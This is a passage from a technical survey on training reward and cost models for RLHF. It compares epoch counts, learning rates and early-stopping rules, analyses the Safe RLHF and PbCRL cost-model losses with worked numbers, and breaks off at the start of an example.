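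Their training data suggest another reason the extra epochs did so little harm. For most pairs, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses stayed close to zero from the second epoch to the fifth. A model that had memorised those pairs would have given them large positive gaps. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and their learning rate may have been too low for it to fit individual pairs. The model was confident about relatively few pairs, and its confident predictions mostly followed response length, even when they were wrong. Stable accuracy over five epochs can therefore mean the model has learned very little from most of the data.

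*VideoScore2* (2025), which scores AI-generated videos, offers indirect evidence for two epochs. The model did better after two epochs than after one or three. Average accuracy was 37.6% after one epoch and 40.5% after three, so stopping an epoch early hurt accuracy more than training an epoch too long. But the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on example evaluations, not with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its tendency to overfit may be different.

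The table compares the studies of reward models, including two from earlier sections.

| Source | Pairs | Learning rate | Epochs compared | Finding | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | – | 9e-6 | One and more | One was best | Validation loss |
| Zhu and colleagues | – | 1e-5 | Several | Overfitting began after one to two | Held-out loss |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | 58,000 and 137,000 | – | Up to three | One was best | Validation accuracy |
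| Singhal and colleagues | 18,000 to 100,000 | 1e-5 | Up to five | No significant fall by the fifth | Held-out accuracy |
| *D2PO* | 1,600 | 1e-4 | Up to five | One to three were usually enough | Held-out results |
| *RewardBench 2*, main sweep | 270,000 | 1e-6 and 3e-6 | One to three | Two were best | Benchmark score |
| *RewardBench 2*, main sweep | 270,000 | 2e-5 | One to three | One was best | Benchmark score |
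| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 | 2e-6 | One and more | One was best | Mainly RewardBench |

### Why the findings disagree

**Learning rate** is the best-tested explanation, because the *RewardBench 2* sweep varied the rate and the number of epochs together. It may also account for the InstructGPT result. Ouyang and colleagues used a rate of 9e-6, which lies between the sweep's middle rate, where a second epoch helped, and its highest, where it hurt. But their model, data and batch size were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Nemotron-Cascade* is harder to reconcile with the sweep, since its rate of 2e-6 falls in the range where the Tulu model gained from a second epoch. Its model is nine times as large and may need a lower rate, but the developers don't report testing this.

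Researchers have also partly tested whether the choice of metric matters. *RewardBench 2* gives results for some of its models on three other tests: the original RewardBench, RM-Bench, and a set of human votes between chatbot answers. Within each row below, the models differ only in their number of epochs.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Human votes |
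|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu after reinforcement learning, both datasets | 1e-6 | 1 → 2 | 64.9 → 68.5 | 81.6 → 83.7 | 67.2 → 69.1 | 61.9 → 61.8 |
| Tulu SFT, 270,000 pairs | 1e-6 | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 78.5 → 78.4 | 67.3 → 67.5 | 62.6 → 60.6 |
| Tulu SFT, 270,000 pairs | 2e-5 | 1 → 3 | 55.5 → 49.8 | 76.2 → 77.0 | 65.9 → 66.3 | 62.5 → 59.5 |

At the highest learning rate, two more epochs lowered the RewardBench 2 score by nearly 6 points but slightly raised the scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Extra epochs never improved agreement with human votes, even when they improved all three other scores. This could help explain why Ouyang and colleagues and Verhoeven and colleagues, who used held-out human preferences, favoured one epoch. It doesn't explain the *Nemotron-Cascade* result, because extra epochs had, if anything, a better effect on scores on the original RewardBench than on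 RewardBench 2. With one model per setting, the smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance.

**Repeated prompts and responses.** An epoch is a poor measure of repetition when each response appears in several pairs. If a team ranks four responses per prompt and shuffles the resulting six pairs, the model trains on each response three times per epoch, so it has already used every response three times before the second epoch starts. Ouyang and colleagues stopped their model from overfitting within one epoch by putting each prompt's pairs in the same batch. None of these studies has tested whether datasets with many pairs per prompt need fewer epochs than datasets with one.

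The table shows no clear relationship between dataset size and the best number of epochs. *Nemotron-Cascade* and the Skywork runs each used about 80,000 pairs but did best with different numbers of epochs, although the Skywork gain was small. Cohere's reward models collapsed on a second epoch despite having millions of pairs. A proper test would train on subsets of one dataset, with several epoch counts for each. *RewardBench 2* did train on subsets and found that performance fell, but it doesn't report how the best number of epochs changed.

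**Label noise.** In theory, noisier labels should favour fewer epochs. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, the general rule stopped improving at a gap of 2.2. With a third of the labels wrong, it would stop at 0.7. GPT-4o may label pairs more consistently than a large group of people does, which could help explain why a second pass over the Tulu data did no harm.

These studies don't test that prediction. Aouad and colleagues came close by training on the same pairs with clean and with noisy labels, which differed on 33.6% of pairs, but they trained for only one epoch. *RewardBench 2* also includes models that its developers deliberately trained on reversed labels, but the three with published settings were trained for only one epoch each.

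**Starting model.** Wang and colleagues found that a model already trained on 15 million preference examples was ahead at first, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model caught up with more training and finished slightly higher, at 95.2% against 94.1%. A model that already predicts preferences well probably needs fewer updates. Model size may matter too, since larger networks can memorise more easily, but none of these studies compared epoch counts across sizes.

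Until someone tests these factors separately, it makes sense to tune the number of epochs together with the learning rate. A team that copies a rate from a published recipe should also check how many updates that recipe used. If the rate is constant, the team can compare one, two and three epochs using checkpoints from a single run. If the rate decays, the team needs a separate run for each length, because a checkpoint after the first epoch of a three-epoch run hasn't had the small final updates of a complete one-epoch run.

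## Rules for stopping a run

A stopping rule determines when training ends and which checkpoint the team keeps. The simplest rule fixes both in advance. Others use the validation pairs or the training loss, and one adjusts a penalty instead of the length of the run.

### A fixed number of epochs

The team picks a number of epochs, trains for that long and keeps the final model. The run needs no validation set, so the model can train on every label, and the learning-rate schedule ends as planned. But the team needs a good reason for the number, such as its own cross-validation results, because published evidence on epoch counts is too mixed to justify a choice.

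A fixed number of epochs fails as a stopping rule when the size of the dataset changes, because the number of updates changes too. At a batch size of 32, three epochs make 75 updates on 800 pairs but 150 on 1,600. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a team runs five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 pairs and then trains on all of them. Each cross-validation run uses 800 pairs, so two epochs make 50 updates, compared with about 62 in the final run. With a difference this small, the team can defensibly match either the epochs or the updates.

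Singhal and colleagues found a larger difference. Some reward models they trained on modified data took longer to converge than those trained on the original data, so they trained each model until its held-out accuracy stopped rising.

### Patience and the best checkpoint

The usual formal version of that approach works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint and measure the validation loss or accuracy.
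2. If the result is the best so far, set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches a chosen number, the patience, stop training and restore the best checkpoint.

Suppose seven checks give these validation losses:

| Check | Validation loss | Best so far | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1 |
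| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 2 |

With a patience of 1, training stops at the fourth check and the team restores the third checkpoint. With a patience of 2, training continues through the small rise and stops at the seventh check, and the team restores the fifth checkpoint. The improvement between those two checkpoints, from 0.60 to 0.59, could easily be chance on 100 validation pairs. Restoring the best checkpoint matters more here than the exact patience, since the final model has a loss of 0.66, no better than at the first check.

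Some programs stop only when the counter exceeds the patience. In such a program, a run with a patience of 1 would also continue to the seventh check and return the fifth checkpoint, so the same patience can give different models in different programs.

The amount of training that a patience setting covers also depends on the interval between checks. If the team checks every 5 updates, a patience of 2 covers 10 updates, less than half an epoch at 25 updates per epoch. During warm-up the loss may stay near 0.69 for several checks, and a short patience would then end the run before the model had learned anything. The team can avoid this by starting the counter after the first epoch. The metric also matters, because a rule based on loss may stop the run when the scores have grown but the rankings are as good as before.

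The only drawbacks of a long patience are extra computing time and a slightly higher chance of picking a checkpoint that scored well by luck. For a team with 800 training pairs, the simplest approach is to train for clearly too long and then choose among the saved checkpoints.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a patience of 50 epochs when training reward models for a racing game, a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots. They compared the Bradley–Terry loss with one they proposed. Their stopping rule combined validation-style loss and accuracy with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's rankings agree with a person's. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 72% gives 0.44.

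After each epoch, the model counted as improved if the coefficient had not fallen and either the accuracy had risen or the loss had dropped by more than 0.0001. The rule therefore gives rankings priority over loss, so a checkpoint that ranks more pairs correctly can still count as an improvement when inflated scores raise its loss. Training ran for at most 500 epochs for the racing game and 5,000 for the other tasks.

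Fifty epochs is far more than a language model could safely train for, but the lunar lander's reward model was only a weighted sum of eight features, so it had little capacity to memorise individual pairs. Muslimani and colleagues fitted it to 148 preferences, so at a batch size of 8 the patience amounted to about 950 updates. The same patience is riskier for the neural networks they trained for the robots. Their description of the procedure doesn't mention held-out pairs. If the metrics came from the training pairs, the rule could detect that learning had stalled but not that the model had overfitted.

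The study is one of the few that searched over batch sizes on very small preference datasets:

| Task | Preferences | Batch sizes tried | Chosen with the Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, aggressive or timid | 118 | 4, 8, 12 | 8 (aggressive), 4 (timid) |
| Lunar lander | 148 | 8, 16, 24 | 8 |
| Racing, fast | 1,429 | 8, 16, 32 | 8 |
| Simulated robots | about 4,700 to 11,200 per annotator | 128, 256, 512 | No consistent choice |

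For the robots, the researchers tuned a separate model for each of 13 annotators. The selected batch size was 128 for four annotators, 256 for five and 512 for four, so either batch size mattered little in that range or the comparison was too noisy to show a difference. Early stopping let each setting train until it stopped improving, which is fairer to settings that learn slowly than a fixed number of epochs.

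### A plateau in the training loss

A team that can't spare validation pairs may stop when the training loss levels off. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, used such a rule in LEOPARD, a method that trains a reward model on preference pairs and demonstrations, which are recordings of good or bad behaviour. They stopped once the training loss had changed by less than 10% from the previous step three times in a row.

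| Step | Training loss | Change | Small changes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 13.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 13.3% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 7.7% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 6.3% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 4.4% | 3 |

On these losses, the rule stops training at the sixth step, although the loss is still falling. Brown and colleagues also set a limit of 256 epochs on the smallest data source, but their runs rarely reached that limit.

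LEOPARD does not train the reward model for a fixed number of steps, because the mixture of data changes every round as it alternates between collecting comparisons, training the reward model and training the agent. Demonstrations usually look very different from the agent's own behaviour, so a reward model can learn to separate them within a few epochs and then overfit. The preference pairs compare clips of the agent with each other, which takes longer to learn, so no single number of steps suits both demonstrations and preferences. An epoch also has no clear meaning here, because each batch draws separately from sources of different sizes.

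Brown and colleagues report that the rule balanced learning and overfitting well in practice. Their published comparison with fixed epoch counts, however, covers an older method called AILP and not LEOPARD itself. With preferences and demonstrations together, AILP's average final reward over 16 seeds was:

| Reward-model training per round | Lunar lander | Ant (a four-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
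| Plateau rule | −684 | −1,130 |
| 1 epoch | −2,010 | −237 |
| 2 epochs | −2,270 | −300 |
| 4 epochs | −1,930 | 150 |
| 8 epochs | −813 | 148 |

The plateau rule had the best average on the lunar lander, but its lead over training for eight epochs was well within the margin of error, and the rule was clearly the worst on Ant. So the comparison doesn't show that a plateau rule is reliably better than a fixed number of epochs.

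Such a rule can't detect overfitting because it uses no information about unseen pairs. Suppose two models produce the training losses in the worked example, but one finishes with a validation loss of 0.50 and the other with 0.80. The rule stops both at the same step. Memorisation can also prolong training. Verhoeven and colleagues saw the training loss drop sharply at the start of each new epoch, and a drop like that would reset the count of small changes to zero.

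The effect of the 10% threshold also depends on how much the model changes between measurements. A large language model with a low learning rate might start with losses of 0.69, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66. Each change is under 2%, so the rule would end the run after three updates. With batches of 8 pairs, the rule can instead fail to end the run, because the loss often jumps by more than 10% depending on which pairs are in the batch. For a language model, it is better to compare average losses over a whole epoch, or a large part of one.

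Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also worked without a validation set. When they assumed that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones, the training loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so a run could easily end on a spike. They therefore trained for 5,000 epochs and kept the reward function from the epoch with the lowest training loss.

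Knox and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the lowest training loss and found no evidence of overfitting, which is unsurprising because their reward function was a weighted sum of features of a simple map. Their largest training set had 1,812 human preferences. For more complex models, they recommend using validation loss instead. In a large network, training loss is usually lowest near the end of the run, so their rule would tend to select the most overfitted checkpoint.

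### Adjusting a penalty to hold the gap

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues controlled overfitting with L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. They held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, and tuned the coefficient to keep validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. This means raising the coefficient when the ratio goes above 1.5 and lowering it when the ratio falls below 1.1. On some tasks they also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

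This suited their setting, where new comparisons kept arriving while the agent trained and the reward model had no natural last epoch. However, it left only about 440 of the 700 comparisons for training.

A good ratio doesn't guarantee a good model. A training loss of 0.60 and a validation loss of 0.70 give a ratio of 1.17, which is inside the range, even though the model does worse than one that gives every pair a probability of 50%. A training loss of 0.10 and a validation loss of 0.17 give a ratio of 1.7, so the rule would strengthen the penalty on a much better model. The team therefore has to watch the validation loss as well as the ratio.

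### Why early stopping acts like a penalty

Early stopping and an L2 penalty both keep weights small, and for linear least squares the connection is easy to derive. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and training minimises half the average squared error. Along each principal direction of the loss, the error is a parabola with curvature λ, and its lowest point is at the fully fitted weight ŵ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η removes a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance:

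w(t + 1) − ŵ = (1 − ηλ)(w(t) − ŵ).

Starting from zero, the weight after t steps is

w(t) = [1 − (1 − ηλ)^t] ŵ.

Now add a penalty of ½αw² and train to the end instead. At the minimum, the slopes of the error and the penalty cancel, so λ(w − ŵ) + αw = 0, which gives

w = [λ / (λ + α)] ŵ.

Early stopping and an L2 penalty both multiply the fully fitted weight by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 where the curvature λ is high and close to 0 where it is low. When ηλt is small, the factor is about ηλt for early stopping and about λ/α for the penalty. These match if α = 1/(ηt), so training for twice as long is like halving the penalty.

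The curvature reflects how much the training data contain of a feature. If a feature differs by 1 between the two responses in some share of the pairs, is equal in the rest and is uncorrelated with the other features, its curvature equals that share. With a learning rate of 0.1, stopping after 50 steps corresponds to a penalty of 0.2:

| Share of pairs with the feature | Weight kept by stopping after 50 steps | Weight kept by the penalty |
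|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 83% |
| 20% | 64% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

Both methods keep almost none of the weight on a detail that occurs in one pair in a hundred, which is how they limit memorisation. They differ more on common features, where early stopping keeps up to about 1.3 times as much of the weight as the other method.

Reward-model training differs from this derivation in several ways. For small gaps d, the Bradley–Terry loss is approximately a constant plus (d − 2)²/8, so early training resembles least squares with a target gap of 2 for every pair. The resemblance ends as the gaps grow, because the loss has no finite solution on separable pairs and so has no equivalent of ŵ. A pretrained network doesn't start from zero, so stopping early keeps its weights close to their pretrained values, which may not be small. Its features also change during training. Adam enlarges the steps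 for parameters with small gradients, which weakens the protection against rare details.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many parameters as examples. Logistic regression has the same loss as a linear Bradley–Terry model. The paper assumes normally distributed features and plain gradient descent starting from zero. With the ideal stopping time, the loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training continues to convergence, the loss on new data becomes infinite.

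Training too long also raises the error rate. For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues proved that early stopping can come close to the best possible error rate with polynomially many examples, while any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many. In a simulation with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, both the loss and the error rate on new data were low at a suitable stopping point and rose as the model began to fit every label.

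Early stopping is less closely linked to an L2 penalty here than in least squares, so a team can't convert a stopping time into an exact penalty. For smooth convex losses, Wu and colleagues showed that each early-stopped solution has a corresponding L2-penalised solution whose length differs by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose direction differs by at most 45 degrees. For logistic regression, the distance between the two solutions can shrink to zero in a commonly studied case, but in the worst case it grows without limit.

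Their ideal stopping time isn't a usable rule either, because it depends on the true parameters. In the simpler of their two main results, training stops when the training loss first falls to the value that the true parameters would give on the same data. This suggests a rough check that needs only an estimate of labeller agreement. If two labellers agree on 69% of pairs, the true probabilities would give an average loss between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A training loss well below 0.43 on such data means the model is fitting noise. The check can't find the best checkpoint, because a model can memorise some labels before it has learned every useful rule.

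### Stopping partway through a learning-rate schedule

Many schedules lower the learning rate to near zero by the last planned update. A run that stops early never reaches the low rates, so it differs from a shorter run that completes its own schedule. Suppose a team plans 75 updates, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 1e-5, and stops after 25. The table compares this run with one planned for 25 updates from the start.

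| Run | Rate at update 25 | Sum of the rates over 25 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for 75 updates, stopped at 25 | 6.8e-6 | 2.1e-4 |
| Planned for 25 updates, completed | 4e-7 | 1.3e-4 |

Both models have trained on every pair once, but the stopped run could move its weights about 60% further. In the least-squares derivation, the sum of the learning rates replaces ηt, so the stopped run corresponds to a penalty about 40% weaker.

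The stopped run also ends with more noise in its weights. Each batch pushes them slightly off course, and at a steady learning rate they keep moving around the best point. With plain gradient descent and small steps in a bowl-shaped loss, this movement adds extra loss in proportion to the learning rate. The last updates of a completed schedule remove most of that extra loss.

When the learning rate decays during a run, the validation curve reflects both more training and a lower rate. The loss may improve near the end mainly because the noise in the updates has shrunk, so an earlier checkpoint looks worse than a complete run of that length would have. A short patience can end the run just before that improvement. Low rates also slow memorisation, so a long run may appear safer than the same number of epochs at a constant rate.

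A team can keep the learning rate constant after warm-up while looking for the stopping point. It can then train for a few more updates from the chosen checkpoint while lowering the rate to zero, and keep the result only if the validation loss improves.

If the team has already used a decaying schedule, it can retrain with a shorter one, but a schedule that ends at the best checkpoint's update number is probably too short. In the example, the best checkpoint came at update 25, but a complete straight-line schedule needs 41 updates to reach the same sum of learning rates. That number is only a first guess for a network trained with Adam, so the team should also try shorter and longer schedules. On 800 pairs, separate runs of one, two and three epochs take 150 updates in total, only twice as many as the three-epoch run alone.

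## Stopping and tuning a cost model

Best-of-N sampling with a reward model depends only on the order of the scores. A cost model must order responses correctly and also place each one on the correct side of zero. The sizes of its scores matter too, because developers usually limit a policy's average cost. A team that chooses its checkpoint by ranking accuracy alone can end up with a cost model that ranks responses well but results in the wrong limit on the policy.

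### What an average-cost limit requires

Dai and colleagues first wrote their safety requirement as a cost of zero or less for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. The policy trains on reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

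Suppose a policy gives 90 safe responses with a cost of −1 each and 10 unsafe ones with a cost of 12 each. The average cost is 0.3, so the policy exceeds a limit of zero. A second cost model ranks all the responses the same way and puts them on the same sides of zero, but scores the unsafe ones at 6. The average is now −0.3, so the same policy meets the limit.

Longer training can also change whether a policy meets the cost limit, because it pushes scores further from zero. Doubling every score makes no difference when the limit is zero, but Dai and colleagues required an average cost of −3 or less in the second and third of their three training rounds. A policy that averages −2 fails that test, but it would pass with an average of −4 if the cost model trained until all its scores doubled. A team that changes the stopping point therefore has to reset any non-zero limit.

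Average-cost limits are still in use. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use one to choose among a frozen model's responses. They choose λ using a small sample of prompts and warn that this value may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the sample. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that such a limit "controls only a single moment of the cost distribution" and constrains the whole distribution instead. This makes the sizes of the scores matter even more.

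### The Safe RLHF loss

For each pair, Dai and colleagues add two safety-label terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. Write C(h) for the cost of the response that the judge ranked as more harmful and C(l) for the cost of the other:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(h) − C(l)) − log sigmoid(s(h) × C(h)) − log sigmoid(s(l) × C(l)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Each label term works like a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the safety line and has a cost of zero. Unlike the comparison term, the label terms change when all the costs shift together, which is how they hold the line at zero.

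Suppose the more harmful response is unsafe and has a cost of 1.5, and the other is safe and has a cost of −0.5:

| Term | Loss | Push on the unsafe response | Push on the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (gap of 2) | 0.13 | up 0.12 | down 0.12 |
| Label of the unsafe response | 0.20 | up 0.18 | – |
| Label of the safe response | 0.47 | – | down 0.38 |
| Total | 0.80 | up 0.30 | down 0.50 |

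When one response is safe and the other is unsafe, the comparison and the safety labels push each response's cost in the same direction. The safe response's cost gets the larger push because it is closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. When both responses are safe, the comparison pushes the more harmful response's cost up, while its safety label pushes it down.

Dai and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter cost models with the same settings as their reward models: two epochs, a peak learning rate of 2e-5 and 16 pairs per processor. They don't report testing other settings. In the *RewardBench 2* sweep, a second epoch at that learning rate made reward models worse, so the recipe is worth testing before a team copies it.

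From the second round, they also added a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared cost. For a single labelled response considered alone, this keeps the score between about −3 and 3. The penalty affects how strict a limit of −3 is, so a team should tune the two together.

### Does ranking push safe responses over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this loss has a structural flaw. K responses to a prompt produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels. They calculate that with about five responses, the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost.

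Their calculation doesn't match the Safe RLHF loss, which includes both responses' labels in every pair. A response that appears in four pairs therefore has four label terms, not one. If a safe response has a cost of exactly zero, each label term pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5. Each comparison with a response whose cost is below zero pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5, so the net push is downward however many responses there are.

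In the example, the safer of two safe responses has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other ends up with a cost of 0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe. With one label term per comparison, the second response's cost is −0.45, which correctly classifies it as safe.

The objection does apply to code that counts each label only once. With four safer alternatives fixed at −0.9, a safe response would then settle at about 0.7. A team should check how its code weights the two kinds of term. Contradictory labels can also cause the problem, for example when a judge labels a response safe but ranks it as more harmful than one labelled unsafe.

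A second calculation in the paper gives a safe response a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.609. The model has ordered them correctly, yet Pandit and colleagues report a comparison loss of 11.736 and a total loss of 12.212. They treat the safe response as the "winner", which reverses the comparison, because the winner in Safe RLHF's cost data is the more harmful response.

The reported figures are also too high for the formula as printed, which gives a comparison loss of about 3.55. With the responses in the correct places, the comparison loss is 0.03 and the total is 0.44. Most of that total comes from the label of the safe response, which scores less than 1 below the line.

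Safe RLHF's cost model sometimes scores safe responses as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues cite a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and received a cost of 0.70. They suggest the model reacts to alarming words, which seems a more likely cause here than the number of comparisons. A few selected examples can't show how common the error is.

Their remedy is to train only on safe-or-unsafe labels, and they report about 92% agreement with human judgements. But when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, it was much less effective at making the policy harmless. The comparisons evidently contain useful information about degrees of harm.

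### PbCRL and the dead zone

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) addresses the opposite error, a cost model that makes a policy look safer than it is. Its method, PbCRL, learns a safety limit for simulated robots and vehicles. In the Button task, for example, a robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Each collision adds 1 to the cost, and the total per 1,000-step episode must average no more than 40.

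The cost model never receives these numbers. It learns from simulated judgements of which of two trajectories cost less and whether each was within the limit. It gives each step a cost, adds up the costs over the trajectory, and treats an average total of zero as the limit.

True costs in such tasks are often heavy-tailed. One collision tends to lead to others, so a few trajectories have very high totals. The labels don't record how high these totals are. Trajectories with 41 and 200 collisions are both labeled unsafe, and a comparison records only which is worse. Li and colleagues found that a standard cost model's scores were distributed too symmetrically and that the model underestimated the average cost.

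Their correction, the dead zone, changes the label term for unsafe trajectories from −log sigmoid(C) to

−log sigmoid(C − δ), with δ > 0.

With δ = 1, an unsafe trajectory with a cost of 1 gets an upward push of 0.50 instead of 0.27. Training therefore keeps raising the cost of unsafe trajectories after they have passed the threshold between safe and unsafe. The label term for safe trajectories is unchanged.

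Li and colleagues prove that, at every step of training, an unsafe trajectory has a higher cost with the dead zone than without it. The proof treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number and considers only the label term. Under the same assumptions, the increase is always smaller than δ. The dead zone therefore matters a lot when costs are around 1 but very little once longer training has raised them to 20, so the best δ depends on when training stops.

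On the Goal task, where a robot has to reach a target and the limit is 20, they compared four values:

| δ | Accuracy | Average true cost | Return (task reward) | Distance from the true cost distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 28.1 | 24.6 | 38.9 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 27.5 | 24.8 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 87% | 18.5 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 16.5 | 22.5 | 29.1 |

The most accurate model did not have the costs closest to the true ones. With δ set to 2, the correction was too large and the robot earned somewhat less reward. The researchers could measure the distance in the last column only because a simulator supplied the true costs, so a team with human labels would need another way to choose δ.

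### Offline training, online updates and early stopping

PbCRL uses 18,000 of its 20,000 simulated queries before policy training begins. These queries compare trajectories from an agent that had access to the true costs, which a real project wouldn't have. The other 2,000 use trajectories from the new policy during its training.

At each online update, the algorithm compares the share of trajectories whose predicted cost is above zero with the share labelled unsafe. δ should rise if the predicted share is too low and fall if it is too high. Li and colleagues describe this as gradient descent on the squared difference between the shares. But a count of costs above zero has no useful gradient, so implementers need a substitute, such as changing δ by a small fixed step.

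The online labels lowered the average true cost on the Goal task from 22.7 to 18.5. On Push, where the robot has to move a box and the cost limit is 35, the cost fell from 37.5 to 34.9, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

The cost model is a three-layer network with 64 units per layer. Li and colleagues trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 1e-4 and a batch size of 512, and used early stopping "to avoid overfitting". The appendix gives no stopping criterion or patience. No ablation compares runs with and without early stopping, so the paper does not show whether it helped.

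The paper's pseudocode also uses "epoch" in an unusual sense, to mean sampling one batch and making one update. A full pass over 18,000 queries takes about 35 updates at this batch size, so a patience of 10 epochs would cover less than a third of a pass. Counting updates instead of epochs would avoid confusion when reproducing the method.

Most of the results depend on error-free labels. When the researchers reversed some of the preference labels on the Goal task, the learned costs moved away from the true distribution:

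| Reversed labels | PbCRL's distance | Standard model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

PbCRL's advantage had disappeared at 30% noise. The agreement rate for safety in Dai and colleagues' data suggests that about 21% of human labels are wrong, which falls between the noise levels in the last two rows. On a driving task, the two methods were about equally close to the truth at every noise level.

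A preliminary language-model experiment used human labels from the Safe RLHF dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with those of a reference model. It judged PbCRL's responses more harmless than the reference model's 82.1% of the time, and Safe RLHF's 76.5% of the time. Helpfulness was about equal, at 80.7% for PbCRL and 79.4% for Safe RLHF.

### The variance term and batch size

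PbCRL's loss also includes a term that rewards differences between costs, because a policy learns slowly when all its trajectories have similar costs:

variance term = −ζ × (variance of the costs in the batch) / (entropy of the preference labels in the batch).

The entropy is 0.69 when half the labels favour the first trajectory and zero when all of them favour the same position. It is meant to measure label noise, but if the pairs are in random order, about half the labels will favour the first trajectory whether they are right or wrong.

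The weight ζ has to be small. On the Goal task, a weight of 0.001 gave a final return of 23.4, compared with 20.7 without the term. With a weight of 0.01, training became unstable and the return fell to 6.5.

The term also makes it unsafe to minimise the training loss fully. Doubling all the costs quadruples their variance but only about doubles the loss on a badly misjudged pair. So once the costs are large enough, increasing them further always lowers the total loss unless something limits the network's output. With a weight of 0.001 and an entropy of 0.69, the term adds −0.14 to the loss when the costs have a standard deviation of 10, and −3.6 when it is 50. The team should leave this term out of the validation loss. Otherwise, a checkpoint can look better just because its costs are larger.

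Batch size affects this term differently from the ordinary loss, because each update pushes every cost away from the batch average in proportion to its distance from it. In a small batch, the average and variance are both noisy, so the same trajectory's cost may be pushed up in one batch and down in the next. If costs were independent and normally distributed, the variance estimate would typically be off by about 4% with 512 pairs and about 37% with 8 pairs. Heavy tails make both errors larger.

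The entropy also causes problems in small batches. If 7 of 8 labels favour the first trajectory, the entropy drops to 0.38 and the variance term nearly doubles. If all the labels favour the same position, the formula divides by zero. By chance, this happens in about one batch in 128 with 8 pairs per batch, and one in 8 with 4 pairs.

Gradient accumulation doesn't solve this if the code computes the variance within each small batch. Sixteen batches of 4 pairs then give a different loss from one batch of 64. A team that can't fit a large batch in memory could fix the entropy at 0.69 and estimate the average cost from a store of recent scores. It should also retune ζ whenever it changes the batch size.

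### Accuracy on the Button task

The Button results show why accuracy is a poor sole metric for deciding when to stop. Li and colleagues trained policies with the standard cost model, with PbCRL and with the true costs, using five random seeds for each:

| Costs used in policy training | Accuracy | Average learned cost (limit 0) | Average true cost (limit 40) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cost model | 82% | −0.51 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
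| PbCRL | 80% | −0.12 | 37.5 | 8.7 |
| True costs | – | – | 38.3 | 9.0 |

Both policies were within the limit according to their learned cost models, but the standard model's policy exceeded the true limit by 27%. The standard model also had the higher accuracy, so a team choosing by accuracy would have picked it. The two-point difference in accuracy is within the variation between seeds, while the difference in true cost is about three standard errors. On Goal and Push, PbCRL had both the higher accuracy and the lower true cost, so accuracy isn't always misleading.

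This compares training methods rather than checkpoints from one run. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that ranking and safety classification can also diverge for language models. From the first round to the third, their cost model's ranking accuracy barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.2%, but its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe responses fell from 95.6% to 85.9%. The later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, which probably made safe and unsafe responses harder to tell apart.

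### Checks at the safety line

A team can check the line directly with held-out responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The invented example below uses 200 responses, 40 of them unsafe, and three checkpoints:

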